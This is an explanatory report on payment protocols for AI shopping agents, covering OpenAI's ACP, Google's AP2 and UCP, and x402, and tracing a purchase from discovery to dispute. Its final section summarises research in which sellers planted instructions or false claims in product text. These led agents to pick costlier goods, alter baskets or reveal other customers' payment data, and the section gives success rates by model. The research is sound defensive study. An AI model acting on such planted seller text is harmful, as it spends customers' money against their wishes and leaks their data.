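# Early Payment Protocols for AI Agents and How Agents Behave in Markets

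## What it means for an AI agent to buy from another agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as searching, sending messages and paying, towards a goal that someone has set. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Since 2025, several companies have published protocols, which are shared technical rules that let agents pay for things. The main ones are the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe; the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google; and x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Over the same period, researchers have built test markets where agents trade with each other, to learn how well they buy and sell and whether they fix prices.

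In most purchases that agents make today, a buying agent acts for a customer and deals with an ordinary shop. Most of the experiments study two-sided agent markets, in which a selling agent also acts for the business. How far their results apply to real shopping depends on what the selling agent changes, which is easiest to see by following one purchase from beginning to end.

### The five steps of a purchase

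PayPal's *Making Sense of the AI Shopping Protocol Moment* (2026) lists what a protocol for shopping agents must cover, from reading what a merchant sells, through checkout and identity checks, to returns and disputes. These fall into five steps: discovery, offer, authorization, settlement and dispute. Suppose an office manager needs lunch for forty people next Thursday, including six vegetarian meals and one nut-free meal, for at most $800.

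Discovery means finding out who could supply the lunch. The office manager would probably open three or four caterers' websites before losing patience, but an agent can read hundreds. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) expect this to make advertising, which competes for scarce human attention, less influential and to give more weight to the algorithm that matches customers with sellers. But the agent still learns only what the caterers chose to publish, and few are likely to mention how their kitchens handle nuts.

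An offer consists of what a seller will supply, the price and the terms. A shop usually posts a price, which the customer accepts or declines. If only the buyer uses an agent, little changes, because the agent reads the same price a person would. If the seller also uses one, the two agents can negotiate an offer for that particular customer over several messages. In both cases, the choice among offers now depends on how a language model weighs them, rather than on a person's judgment.

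Authorization combines the customer's agreement to buy with their bank's agreement to honour the charge. When a person checks out, both happen almost at once. Card systems treat the click on "buy" as good evidence of the customer's agreement. The AP2 documentation points out that when an agent clicks instead, nobody can easily tell whether the customer gave the agent authority for this purchase, whether the request reflects what the customer wanted or a model error, or who is accountable if the purchase goes wrong.

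One remedy is to keep the human click. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, a buy button inside the chatbot that has the customer confirm each step. Another remedy is to replace the click with a digital signature, a code that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, because changing a single character makes the check fail. In AP2, the signed records are called mandates, and one kind states in advance what an agent may buy. The office manager could sign for "lunch for forty, at most $800" and go into a meeting. The signature would later show that the manager had approved those words, but not that the lunch the agent picked was a sensible reading of them.

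Settlement is the transfer that completes the payment. For a card purchase, the merchant normally uses a company called a payment service provider to process the payment. The merchant of record is the business legally responsible for the sale, including refunds and disputes. OpenAI left that role with the shop when it launched Instant Checkout, so ChatGPT passes on the order and the caterer remains the seller. To keep the card number away from the agent, these systems use a card token. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's newest payment product, the card network issues a substitute card number, expiry date and security code, which the merchant charges. In Instant Checkout, the token works only for a set amount at a set merchant, which limits the damage from theft or an agent's mistake.

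Agents can also pay without a card, using a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency. USDC, the main stablecoin in this report, is worth about one US dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and whoever submits a transfer pays the network a fee to record it. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) puts that fee at one cent on recent networks. By July 2026, an executive at Circle, which issues USDC, was citing a fraction of a cent in an announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The difference is negligible on a $780 lunch, but a one-cent fee doubles the price of a one-cent data lookup.

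Suppose an agent orders a nut-free lunch and it arrives with walnuts in the salad. A customer who paid by card can complain to the merchant of record and, if that fails, ask the bank to reverse the charge. No bank can reverse a stablecoin transfer, so a refund depends on the seller or on terms the parties agreed beforehand. Buying through an agent also creates a new kind of dispute, in which the customer denies having asked for the purchase. *AI shops, so you don't drop*, McConnon's article for IBM, quotes Kate Soule, a technical director there, asking whether a purchase that ChatGPT made and the customer disowns would count as fraudulent. Unlike ordinary card fraud, where a stranger uses the card, this purchase was made by the customer's own agent, possibly within its instructions. Disputes are harder to settle when the seller also uses an agent. If the selling agent said the kitchen was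 free of nuts without the caterer's authorization, both the customer and the caterer can blame a program, and the record of the agents' conversation becomes the main evidence.

### Three arrangements

Companies and journalists use "agentic commerce" for several quite different things, and the protocols make more sense once these are apart.

In most of the consumer products, an agent helps a person check out at an ordinary shop. The Agentic Commerce Protocol supports this by carrying the order from the chatbot to the merchant's existing systems. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) also supports it, and covers the whole purchase from discovery to order management. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) describes UCP as a way to spare each business a separate connection to every chatbot and search page. Google made UCP compatible with AP2, which can supply the signed permission.

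If a shop supports no protocol, an agent can point and click through its website as a person would. Rothschild and colleagues thought this a poor substitute, because the agent can ask only what the web form allows, and because businesses that live on advertising may not want visitors who never look at the ads. Some shops have resisted. Vorniceanu (2026), writing in the trade publication *The Paypers*, reports that Amazon wrote to the AI search company Perplexity on 31 October 2025, demanding that it keep its Comet agent off Amazon's sites. A year later, The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reported that Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, citing privacy and security.

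An agent can also pay a machine service for each request. While planning the lunch, the office manager's agent might buy a delivery-time estimate from a mapping service for a cent. Under x402, the service answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Approving each of these payments by hand would be impractical, but software can handle them with little effort, so Rothschild and colleagues expect such tiny purchases to multiply. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, from an industry foundation for agent standards, places some of the fastest activity under the heading "Agents will buy services from other agents". The heading uses "agents" loosely, since a server that returns data for a posted price needs no language model, does not bargain, and is often just an ordinary program with a payment step in front of it.

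In the remaining arrangement, agents represent both buyer and seller. The office manager's agent writes to the caterer's agent, the two agree on a menu and a price, and the buying agent pays. The agents need a channel for messages before they need a way to pay. Two standards provide such a channel, though neither moves money by itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI system to outside tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different vendors send each other messages and tasks.

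AP2 comes closest to a payment protocol for this last case. Google offers it as an extension of A2A, its mandates can record terms that an agent and a merchant have negotiated, and in one of its published samples an agent pays through x402 with no person present. So the protocols can be used in layers and don't compete at every point. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* sorts them similarly, with MCP for finding tools, UCP for checkout, and x402 and a similar standard, MPP, for payments between machines. AP2 leaves developers to decide how their agents negotiate.

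Trade between two agents is also the least deployed of the three. Rothschild and colleagues observed in May 2025 that few publicly available agents were designed to deal with other agents. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie, the companies' own assistants, talked to people but gave other agents no way to connect. Vorniceanu, writing in January 2026, reports a stricter judgement from the research firm Forrester, which found that payments an agent starts and completes without human intervention did not yet exist, and that the systems described this way were mostly assistants that search and filter. Payments without a person present have since become easier to arrange, at least in principle. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 2026) still has the customer's agent pay at existing shops, with a security check by the customer for every purchase, and The Indian Express reports that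 the delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents of any kind. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns consumer shopping more than trade between firms, where deals are less visible.

### Why give the seller an agent too

The economic case for two-sided agent markets rests on the effort it takes buyers and sellers to communicate. Rothschild and colleagues begin with a consumer who is considering changing her tax preparer. Someone else might be cheaper or better, but she would have to explain her finances all over again to find out, so she keeps the preparer she has.

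Suppose a new preparer would charge $60 less, but explaining her records would take two hours, and she would pay $40 an hour to avoid doing it. She is right to stay, because switching would save her $60 but take effort she values at $80. Her present preparer can charge her up to $80 more than an equally good rival before she has reason to leave. If an agent already holds her records and can describe them to twenty preparers' agents, the effort of switching falls close to zero, and so does the overcharge she will accept.

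Businesses have tried to reduce this effort with online forms and voicemail menus, but Rothschild and colleagues think these often just shift it to the customer. A form also limits customers to questions chosen in advance. Catering orders, one of their examples, vary so much that many caterers use a basic contact form and have a person answer unusual requests. A listing may give a price per head, but it probably won't show whether the kitchen can keep one meal away from nuts, or how much the caterer would take off the bill if the office skipped dessert and accepted delivery at eleven. Two agents could settle these details in a conversation that takes almost no effort.

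A buying agent can already search faster and compare more prices on its own, but it needs a selling agent to answer questions about what the listing omits.

Easier communication between agents might also weaken platforms such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable, which charge sellers for introductions to customers and make those matches partly by forcing both sides into a standard format. Rothschild and colleagues expect platforms to remain, since someone still has to vet sellers, offer insurance and settle disputes, but to compete harder because customers could leave more easily. Much depends on which agents are allowed to contact each other. The paper separates *unscripted* communication, in which two agents can discuss anything, from *unrestricted* communication, in which an agent may approach any other. Better models make unscripted communication possible, but companies decide whether to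 allow unrestricted communication, and a company that gives away a popular assistant may prefer to admit only approved sellers and charge them for entry. Meta's free selling agents for business pages, which it launched in March 2025, were open only to users of its own platforms.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment or market data. It assumes, with too little scrutiny, that what the agents tell each other benefits the customer. But sellers can also use this information to their own advantage. A selling agent that learns of the nut allergy can offer the right meal, but if it also learns of the Thursday deadline and the $800 limit, it can guess how much it could charge. A buying agent that opens with "we can spend up to $800" may find that every menu comes to about $795. Whether customers benefit therefore depends on how well their agents choose, bargain and withhold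 information, and finding out requires evidence as well as theory.

### Releases from May 2025 to November 2026

- 6 May 2025: Coinbase launches x402.
- 16 September 2025: Google announces AP2.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI and Stripe release the Agentic Commerce Protocol, together with Instant Checkout in ChatGPT.
- 11 January 2026: Google launches UCP, which it developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retail companies.
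- 24 March 2026: OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) turns the emphasis of ChatGPT shopping towards finding and comparing products. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* quotes the company's admission that the first version of Instant Checkout had lacked flexibility.
- 28 April 2026: Google donates AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, a date that comes from PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announces a new version that covers purchases made while the customer is away.
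- 14 July 2026: the x402 Foundation starts work under the Linux Foundation with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.
- 13 November 2026: OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Wallet, at first for some subscribers in the United States.

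## Checkout in a chatbot: the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Instant Checkout lasted less than six months in its original form, but the protocol still exists.

### One order, message by message

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT for a teapot under $50. ChatGPT can suggest a shop's teapot because the shop has already sent OpenAI a product feed, a file listing its goods with their prices, stock and delivery options. In *Key concepts*, a guide for merchants, OpenAI asks for a new copy every day. A teapot can sell out in less than a day, so the shop has to check its stock again when the customer wants to buy.

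When the customer picks the teapot, ChatGPT opens a checkout session, a record of the order kept on the shop's computers. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the first message needs only the item's identifier and the quantity. The shop replies with the price, tax, delivery options and total, plus any problem the customer should know about. Suppose the teapot costs $40, tax is $3 and standard delivery is $5, for a total of $48. If the customer switches to express delivery at $17, ChatGPT sends that choice and the shop returns the whole order with a new total of $60. The shop calculates the tax and totals, so the language model doesn't have to.

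The customer goes back to standard delivery, checks the address, card and total, and presses "Buy". OpenAI then sends a delegated payment request to the shop's payment service provider. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* requires this request to contain the card details and an "allowance", which names the merchant, checkout session, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. The maximum here is 4800 because the protocol counts in cents. (OpenAI's sample messages are inconsistent here, giving the same 30-cent tax as 30 in one line and 0.30 in another.) The request also includes a score for card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers to see which still work.

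The provider stores the card and returns a token limited by the allowance. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop in the message that completes the checkout, so an ordinary shop never handles the card number. Large merchants with their own certified card storage can arrange to receive it.

The shop can still refuse the order. It runs its own fraud checks, charges the token through its usual provider, and tells ChatGPT whether the order went through. If it didn't, the shop sends a code for the reason, such as a declined payment or a bank's request for an extra identity check. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*, the session locks while the payment is in progress and reopens if the payment fails, so the customer can try another card. Once the payment succeeds, nobody can cancel the order through the session, and a customer who changes their mind has to use the shop's returns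 process.

The shop also handles fulfilment. It sends ChatGPT a signed message when it creates the order and another whenever the order changes, for example when the parcel ships. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* requires every message to contain the full order, not only the change, so losing one message does little harm. Harder problems arise when the protocol has to work with a shop's older systems. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, an account from inside Stripe, Sadanani describes a chatbot that confirms an order which the shop's older software then rejects after a fraud check. The two companies need to agree beforehand which of them tells the customer, and which of them handles a customer who returns to the chat a day later and types "Cancel my order".

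### What a $48 token allows

Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first version of the token to follow OpenAI's specification. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent grants each token to one seller, sets its maximum amount to match the order total, and can revoke it at any time. The seller can see the card's brand and last four digits but not the full number. Stripe also gives the seller fraud scores, including the likelihood that a bot is using the card, which is hard to measure when every legitimate order also arrives through a program.

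If the shop sends the teapot by express without asking and tries to charge $60, the charge should fail, because Stripe defines the maximum as the most a seller can collect with the token. Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* likewise states that a merchant cannot use the token for more than the allowance or for a different session, and Worldpay checks OpenAI's limits before it processes a payment. Because the payment provider enforces the limit, the customer doesn't have to rely on the shop's honesty or on ChatGPT noticing the overcharge. To charge $60 legitimately, the shop has to show the new total in the checkout session and get the customer to confirm it. OpenAI can then request a token for the larger sum.

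If the shop charges $48 twice, the first charge uses up the allowance and the second fails. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists "consumed" as the status of a token that has reached its limit. The outcome is less clear if the shop sends the order in two parcels and charges $30, then $18. Stripe keeps a running count of the amount collected, which suggests that the second charge could go through, but OpenAI's specification describes the token as single-use. The answer may depend on the payment provider.

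If ChatGPT sends the final message and gets no reply, it may send it again, and a careless shop could create two orders. To prevent this, each request carries a unique key that lets the shop recognise a repeat. The spending limit covers one order at a time and sets no overall budget, so a customer who confirms the same teapot in two separate sessions will get two tokens and buy two teapots.

The time limit matters most if a token leaks or a shop is slow. Stripe's sample token expires 24 hours after its creation, so a shop that waited three days to submit the payment would be too late.

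None of these limits concerns the goods. A shop can collect the full $48 and send a cracked teapot, and every check will pass. The customer then has only the usual remedies for a card purchase.

### What the protocol leaves to the chatbot

ACP does not specify how a chatbot should choose which products to show. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that results were unsponsored and ranked only by relevance, and that the fee it charged merchants did not influence them. In the same announcement, it said that when several merchants sold an identical product, ChatGPT's ranking factors included whether each merchant had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was to improve the customer's experience, which may be true, since buying inside the chat takes fewer steps, but it also favoured merchants who paid the fee. An outsider could not detect a biased ranking by reading the protocol's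 messages.

ACP also doesn't check whether the purchase was sensible. Its messages would look the same if another shop sold the same teapot for $31. The request that opens a session has fields for the items, the buyer and the delivery address, but none for what the customer asked for. If the customer said "dishwasher-safe" and ChatGPT picked a teapot that isn't, the order records only that the customer pressed "Buy". Google's mandates are an attempt to keep a better record. ACP relies on the customer to catch mistakes on the confirmation screen, which works less well if people stop reading carefully or let the agent decide.

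### The record of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 for customers in the United States, who could buy one item at a time from American sellers on Etsy. It said more than a million merchants using Shopify's online shop software, including Glossier, Skims, Spanx and Vuori, would follow "soon". ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the feature might eventually take significant market share from Google's search advertising. Walmart announced a deal with OpenAI on 14 October, according to Digiday's *How retail execs will evaluate ChatGPT checkout this holiday season*. Two weeks later PayPal agreed to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT, and its shares rose 9.3% in early trading, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025).

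Very few of the promised shops joined. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). That count covered ChatGPT and rival tools, so the number using Instant Checkout was probably smaller.

OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout that month. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March. A spokesperson confirmed to reporters that purchases would move into retailers' apps inside ChatGPT, and on 24 March OpenAI announced that merchants would use their own checkouts. TechInformed noted, however, that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

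OpenAI blamed a lack of flexibility, and Sadanani's account suggests what merchants were missing. Most purchases through agents worked like a guest checkout. Shops learned who the customer was only at the moment of purchase, so they struggled to apply loyalty benefits and personal discounts. Walmart's replacement app lets customers link their accounts, use its loyalty scheme and pay through Walmart.

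Customers were also reluctant to buy in the chat. Search Engine Land reported OpenAI's finding that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there. This is weak evidence by itself, because customers rarely saw a "Buy" button. Walmart's experience is better evidence, since it compares two ways of buying from the same retailer. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) cites a Walmart executive, Daniel Danker, who said that conversion, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy. Even so, a threefold gap makes it unlikely that the extra click was what put customers off. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*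 reports the firm's March 2026 survey, in which adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI answer engines ranked completing a purchase as their least common use.

Cost may have put off some merchants. The newsletter Silk Road Nexus, in *OpenAI Killed Instant Checkout. OpenAI's failure is not an Agentic commerce failure*, puts OpenAI's fee at 4% of each sale, on top of Stripe's processing charge. OpenAI's fee on the $48 order would be $1.92.

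The protocol remained in use, but in a different role. By late March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and other large retailers were using ACP to supply ChatGPT with product information, and Shopify's merchants completed sales in their own shops, which opened in a browser window. Some apps still offered checkout inside the chat. In *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, the payment company Checkout.com explains how a merchant's app can create a checkout session and return the total to ChatGPT for the customer to confirm. Stripe had shipped four releases of ACP within about six months, and its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a creator of the standard, along with Stripe and OpenAI.

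### How the Universal Commerce Protocol compares

Google and Shopify presented the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) at a retail conference less than four months after ACP's release. Search Engine Journal's *Selling To AI* calls the two standards competing visions of the same change, in which checkout goes from a web page to an exchange of messages.

ACP and UCP differ from the start of a purchase. OpenAI had to collect product feeds for a new shopping service, whereas Google already had its Shopping Graph, a database of fifty billion product listings, according to Silk Road Nexus. Before a UCP order begins, the shop publishes a list of the functions it supports, and the agent works out which of them it also supports. An agent that can't apply a shop's members' discount, for instance, could find that out before the customer has chosen anything. The first version of ACP had no such step, so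 an agent would learn what a shop could do from the shop's replies during checkout.

From there, ACP and UCP follow roughly the same steps, and Adyen publishes a table for merchants that matches each step of an ACP checkout to its UCP equivalent. Payment differs more, since Adyen's instructions for ACP use the delegated token described above, while those for UCP use tokens from Google Pay, which many customers already have on their phones. Both protocols then send updates about the order.

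Silk Road Nexus argues that Instant Checkout failed because of ACP's design, which suited only simple purchases of a single item and gave the agent no advance knowledge of the shop. The criticism about advance knowledge is fair, but the single-item limit came from Instant Checkout, not the protocol, since an ACP session accepts a list of items. The newsletter also mentions that OpenAI had not built a system for collecting sales tax, but OpenAI's guide gives that task to the merchant. A difference in message design does not explain why Walmart's customers bought less in the chat than on its website.

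A fairer test would be whether shops sell more through UCP. Gap began such a test in March 2026, when it started selling its clothes directly in Google's Gemini chatbot. Axios described this as an early trial of whether shoppers would change their habits. The two protocols' designs have also become more alike. Sadanani reports that ACP has since gained extensions, starting with discounts, and a built-in way for buyers to identify themselves. Many shops may never need to choose between the two, because Stripe sells a service that connects a merchant to both.

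### Cards that agents can use at ordinary shops

Both protocols require work from every shop or its software supplier, and that work went slowly for Instant Checkout. Visa and Mastercard instead build the permission into the card credential. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes how Stripe obtains an "agentic network token" from either company. The token is limited to what the customer has authorised, and an agent can use it at any seller that accepts agent payments and that card brand. A Shared Payment Token is tied to one seller, so the network token better suits an agent that hasn't yet chosen where to shop, but a confused agent could also spend with it at more sellers. Mastercard also plans to support business purchases, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch.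 Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's coding agents might one day use Visa credentials to buy extra computing within limits their users set. For now, Visa expects a person to approve most purchases.

OpenAI took this route with ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. The customer approves the items, the total and the card with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network then issues the substitute card number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, adds that each approval creates a record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy, and that OpenAI takes no cut of sales for now. The company expects customers will eventually let their agents handle whole purchases, within limits on spending, product category or time period.

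The Wallet's substitute card numbers work in a shop's existing checkout, so OpenAI no longer has to sign up merchants one at a time, but its agents still have to get past shops' bot defences. Online shops have long tried to stop automated buyers, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that they must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks shops to adopt Web Bot Auth, which lets a site verify signed requests from a known agent. It is also working with four fraud-detection companies so that their software does not reject genuine orders. Some businesses want to keep agents out altogether. United Airlines, for example, said two days before the Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets.

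## Signed permission to buy: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that a customer, a shop and a bank could prove afterwards what an agent had permission to buy. Suppose a customer finds a $119 charge for running shoes on their card statement and tells the bank they never agreed to it. If an agent bought the shoes overnight, the shop can't point to the customer's click on "Buy" as evidence. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says banks and regulators will still want to know what the customer authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds.

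Under AP2, the companies involved check the purchase against the customer's signed mandate before any money moves.

### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

Version 0.1, from September 2025, used three mandates. According to *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026), an intent mandate recorded what the customer wanted, a cart mandate listed the items and price, and a payment mandate authorized the transfer. The intent could be an ordinary sentence such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10", which people can understand but simple code can't check. Version 0.1 dealt mainly with customers who stayed to approve the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers had found ways to reuse version 0.1's mandates in transactions the customer had not approved.

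Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment companies. Either can be closed, applying to one finished order, or open, giving permission in advance. An open mandate contains constraints, conditions that a program can check, such as a maximum price.

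The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent, which is the customer's buying agent, finds the goods and assembles the order.
- The merchant signs the order and supplies the goods.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases them for authorized purchases.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the shop.
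- The trusted surface is the screen where the customer reads and approves a mandate.

One company can fill several of these roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other roles may, but every check of a mandate must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time.

### When the customer approves the basket

Suppose the agent finds a pair of running shoes for $109 while the customer is still in the chat. The shop signs an order that lists the shoes and the total. The agent passes the details to the trusted surface, perhaps a confirmation page in the customer's wallet app, where the customer reads them and approves with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.

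Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the shop's order. Any change to the order changes the hash, so a thief can't reuse the approval for the $109 shoes to buy a $900 television.

The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this order. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the order it signed. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that order before taking the money. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt that records whether their step succeeded and contains the hash of the mandate they acted on.

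This process is too elaborate for most purchases that the customer has just seen and approved. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace it. AP2 is more useful when the customer is away.

### When the customer is away

Suppose the customer says, "Running shoes, at most $120, from these two shops," and goes to bed. The price limit and the shops are easy to express as constraints. "Running shoes" is harder, because the line-item constraint in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* matches product identifiers and has no entry for a category. The agent therefore has to search before the customer goes to bed and list the exact shoes that are acceptable, including the size. Say it finds three suitable models and asks for permission to buy one pair of any of them.

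The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, and the customer approves the conditions on the trusted surface, which then signs the open mandates. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so someone who copied it could not use it without the agent's secret key. Mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows. The documentation's sample mandates last one hour, but a customer waiting for a sale might need them to last several weeks, which also gives an attacker more time.

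Overnight, one of the shops cuts the price of a listed shoe to $95. The agent requests a signed order, writes closed mandates for it, and signs them with its own key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The shop checks the items and whether it is on the list, and the credential provider checks the amount and the payee. If either can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the customer back to decide.

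The agent shows each company only the parts of an open mandate that it needs, so the shop does not have to see the name of its rival or the other two shoes. The $120 limit is in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment companies. This partly protects the customer from a shop that would raise its price to match the limit. But a shop that processes its own payments would see the limit, and the agent might also reveal it while bargaining.

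Applying the constraints to some other purchases gives mixed results:

| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A listed shoe for $135 | Stopped | It costs more than $120 |
| A listed shoe for $80 from a third shop | Stopped | The shop is not on the list, although the price is better |
| An unlisted shoe for $90 | Stopped | Its identifier is not on the list |
| A listed shoe with $10 socks, $105 in total | Stopped | The socks match no listed item |
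| A listed shoe for $119 when the other shop charges $89 | Passes | No constraint compares the shops' prices |
| A listed shoe for $95 that the customer can't return | Passes | No constraint covers returns |
| A counterfeit sold under a listed identifier | Passes | The programs check the order, not the goods |

Constraints are also optional. Without the line-item constraint, the agent could spend the $120 on anything the two shops sell. Developers can define new constraints, including one for product categories, but a company whose software doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so a category constraint would work only at shops that had adopted it.

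The agent might also buy the shoes twice, since a second order would meet the same conditions. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, and the language model must not be able to tamper with those receipts. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to, so a compromised agent might still buy twice. For repeat purchases, such as a monthly order of coffee, a mandate can set the frequency, the number of orders and a total budget.

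### What the mandates prove in a dispute

In the dispute over the $119 shoes, an investigator would collect both sets of mandates and receipts, recompute the hash of the shop's order, and confirm that everything matches. The investigator would then check the order against the constraints. If it was for a listed shoe at an allowed shop, the purchase was within the permission on record. If the charge was $135, the credential provider released a payment it should have refused.

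AP2 does not determine who bears the loss, but its documentation describes mandates as evidence that can help card networks settle liability. The specification also does not define how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator would obtain them, so a customer who complained in March might find that nobody had kept a mandate from December.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed for the customer. AP2 allows the signature to come from a separate credential, such as one in the customer's wallet, or from the company that supplies the agent, which signs with its own key after getting the customer's consent. The company's signature shows only that the company vouched for the customer's agreement, so it is much weaker evidence when the customer disputes with the company what appeared on the screen.

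Google and Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent as a companion standard to AP2. Kaushik explains that AP2 defines the permission to buy and passes it between companies, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a bank, card network or shop can check without relying on another company's private logs.

Mandates do not record the messages between a buying agent and a selling agent. If the caterer's agent promised a nut-free meal in a message but the signed order listed only "lunch for forty", AP2's evidence would not include the promise. AP2 leaves the contents of the order open, so the merchant could include the promise there, but someone would have to think of this before a dispute arose.

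### The decision before the signature

A signature protects a transaction's data only from the moment of signing. Before that, the agent reads the product descriptions, chooses the goods and drafts the mandate. A dishonest seller can interfere with these steps through prompt injection, which means placing text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. The purchase can then carry a valid signature even though the customer would not have wanted it.

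AP2's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires developers to treat every language model and every agent as a possible attacker. The protocol relies on constraints to ensure that the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded".

This is a sensible way to design a payment system, but it caps losses only at the spending limit the customer sets. An agent with a $120 limit can still be fooled into wasting $120, and the documentation's concert ticket example allows $1,000.

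Debi and colleagues tested the weakness in January 2026 with a version 0.1 shopping agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They always gave it the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, its rankings were reasonable. When a seller hid an instruction in its product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's preferences, though the customer would have seen the shoes before paying. In ten further trials, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice. The study shows that the weakness exists, but with one model, one request and ten trials per condition, it gives only a rough idea of how often it matters.

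In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman reported a much larger test in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, using Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They put their attacks in the text that merchants supply about their products. Instructions to look up another person's payment methods succeeded in 90% of 50 trials, and instructions to alter the basket succeeded in 56% of 50. A third attack made a factual claim instead of giving an instruction, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

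These rates are for a practised attacker against a small, inexpensive model. The researchers reworded the instructions over three rounds, raising the success rate from 32% to 90% for payment methods and from 14% to 56% for baskets. They measured both on the Gemini Flash-Lite model that the sample code used by default. The 73.3% comes from that model's newer replacement, and the factual claim worked only 23.3% of the time on the older model.

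The factual claim is the hardest of these attacks to stop, because it contains no command for the model to refuse and the basket holds a real product at its listed price. It worked to some degree on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because Claude tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest another product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn not to rely on a seller's claim, but a company that publishes a payment protocol can't choose which model each customer's agent uses.

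The researchers also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant. When the assistant read a web page containing the claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, compared with none of 12 without the claim. The assistant was only giving advice, but the test shows that the weakness extends beyond sample code.

### How much the constraints help

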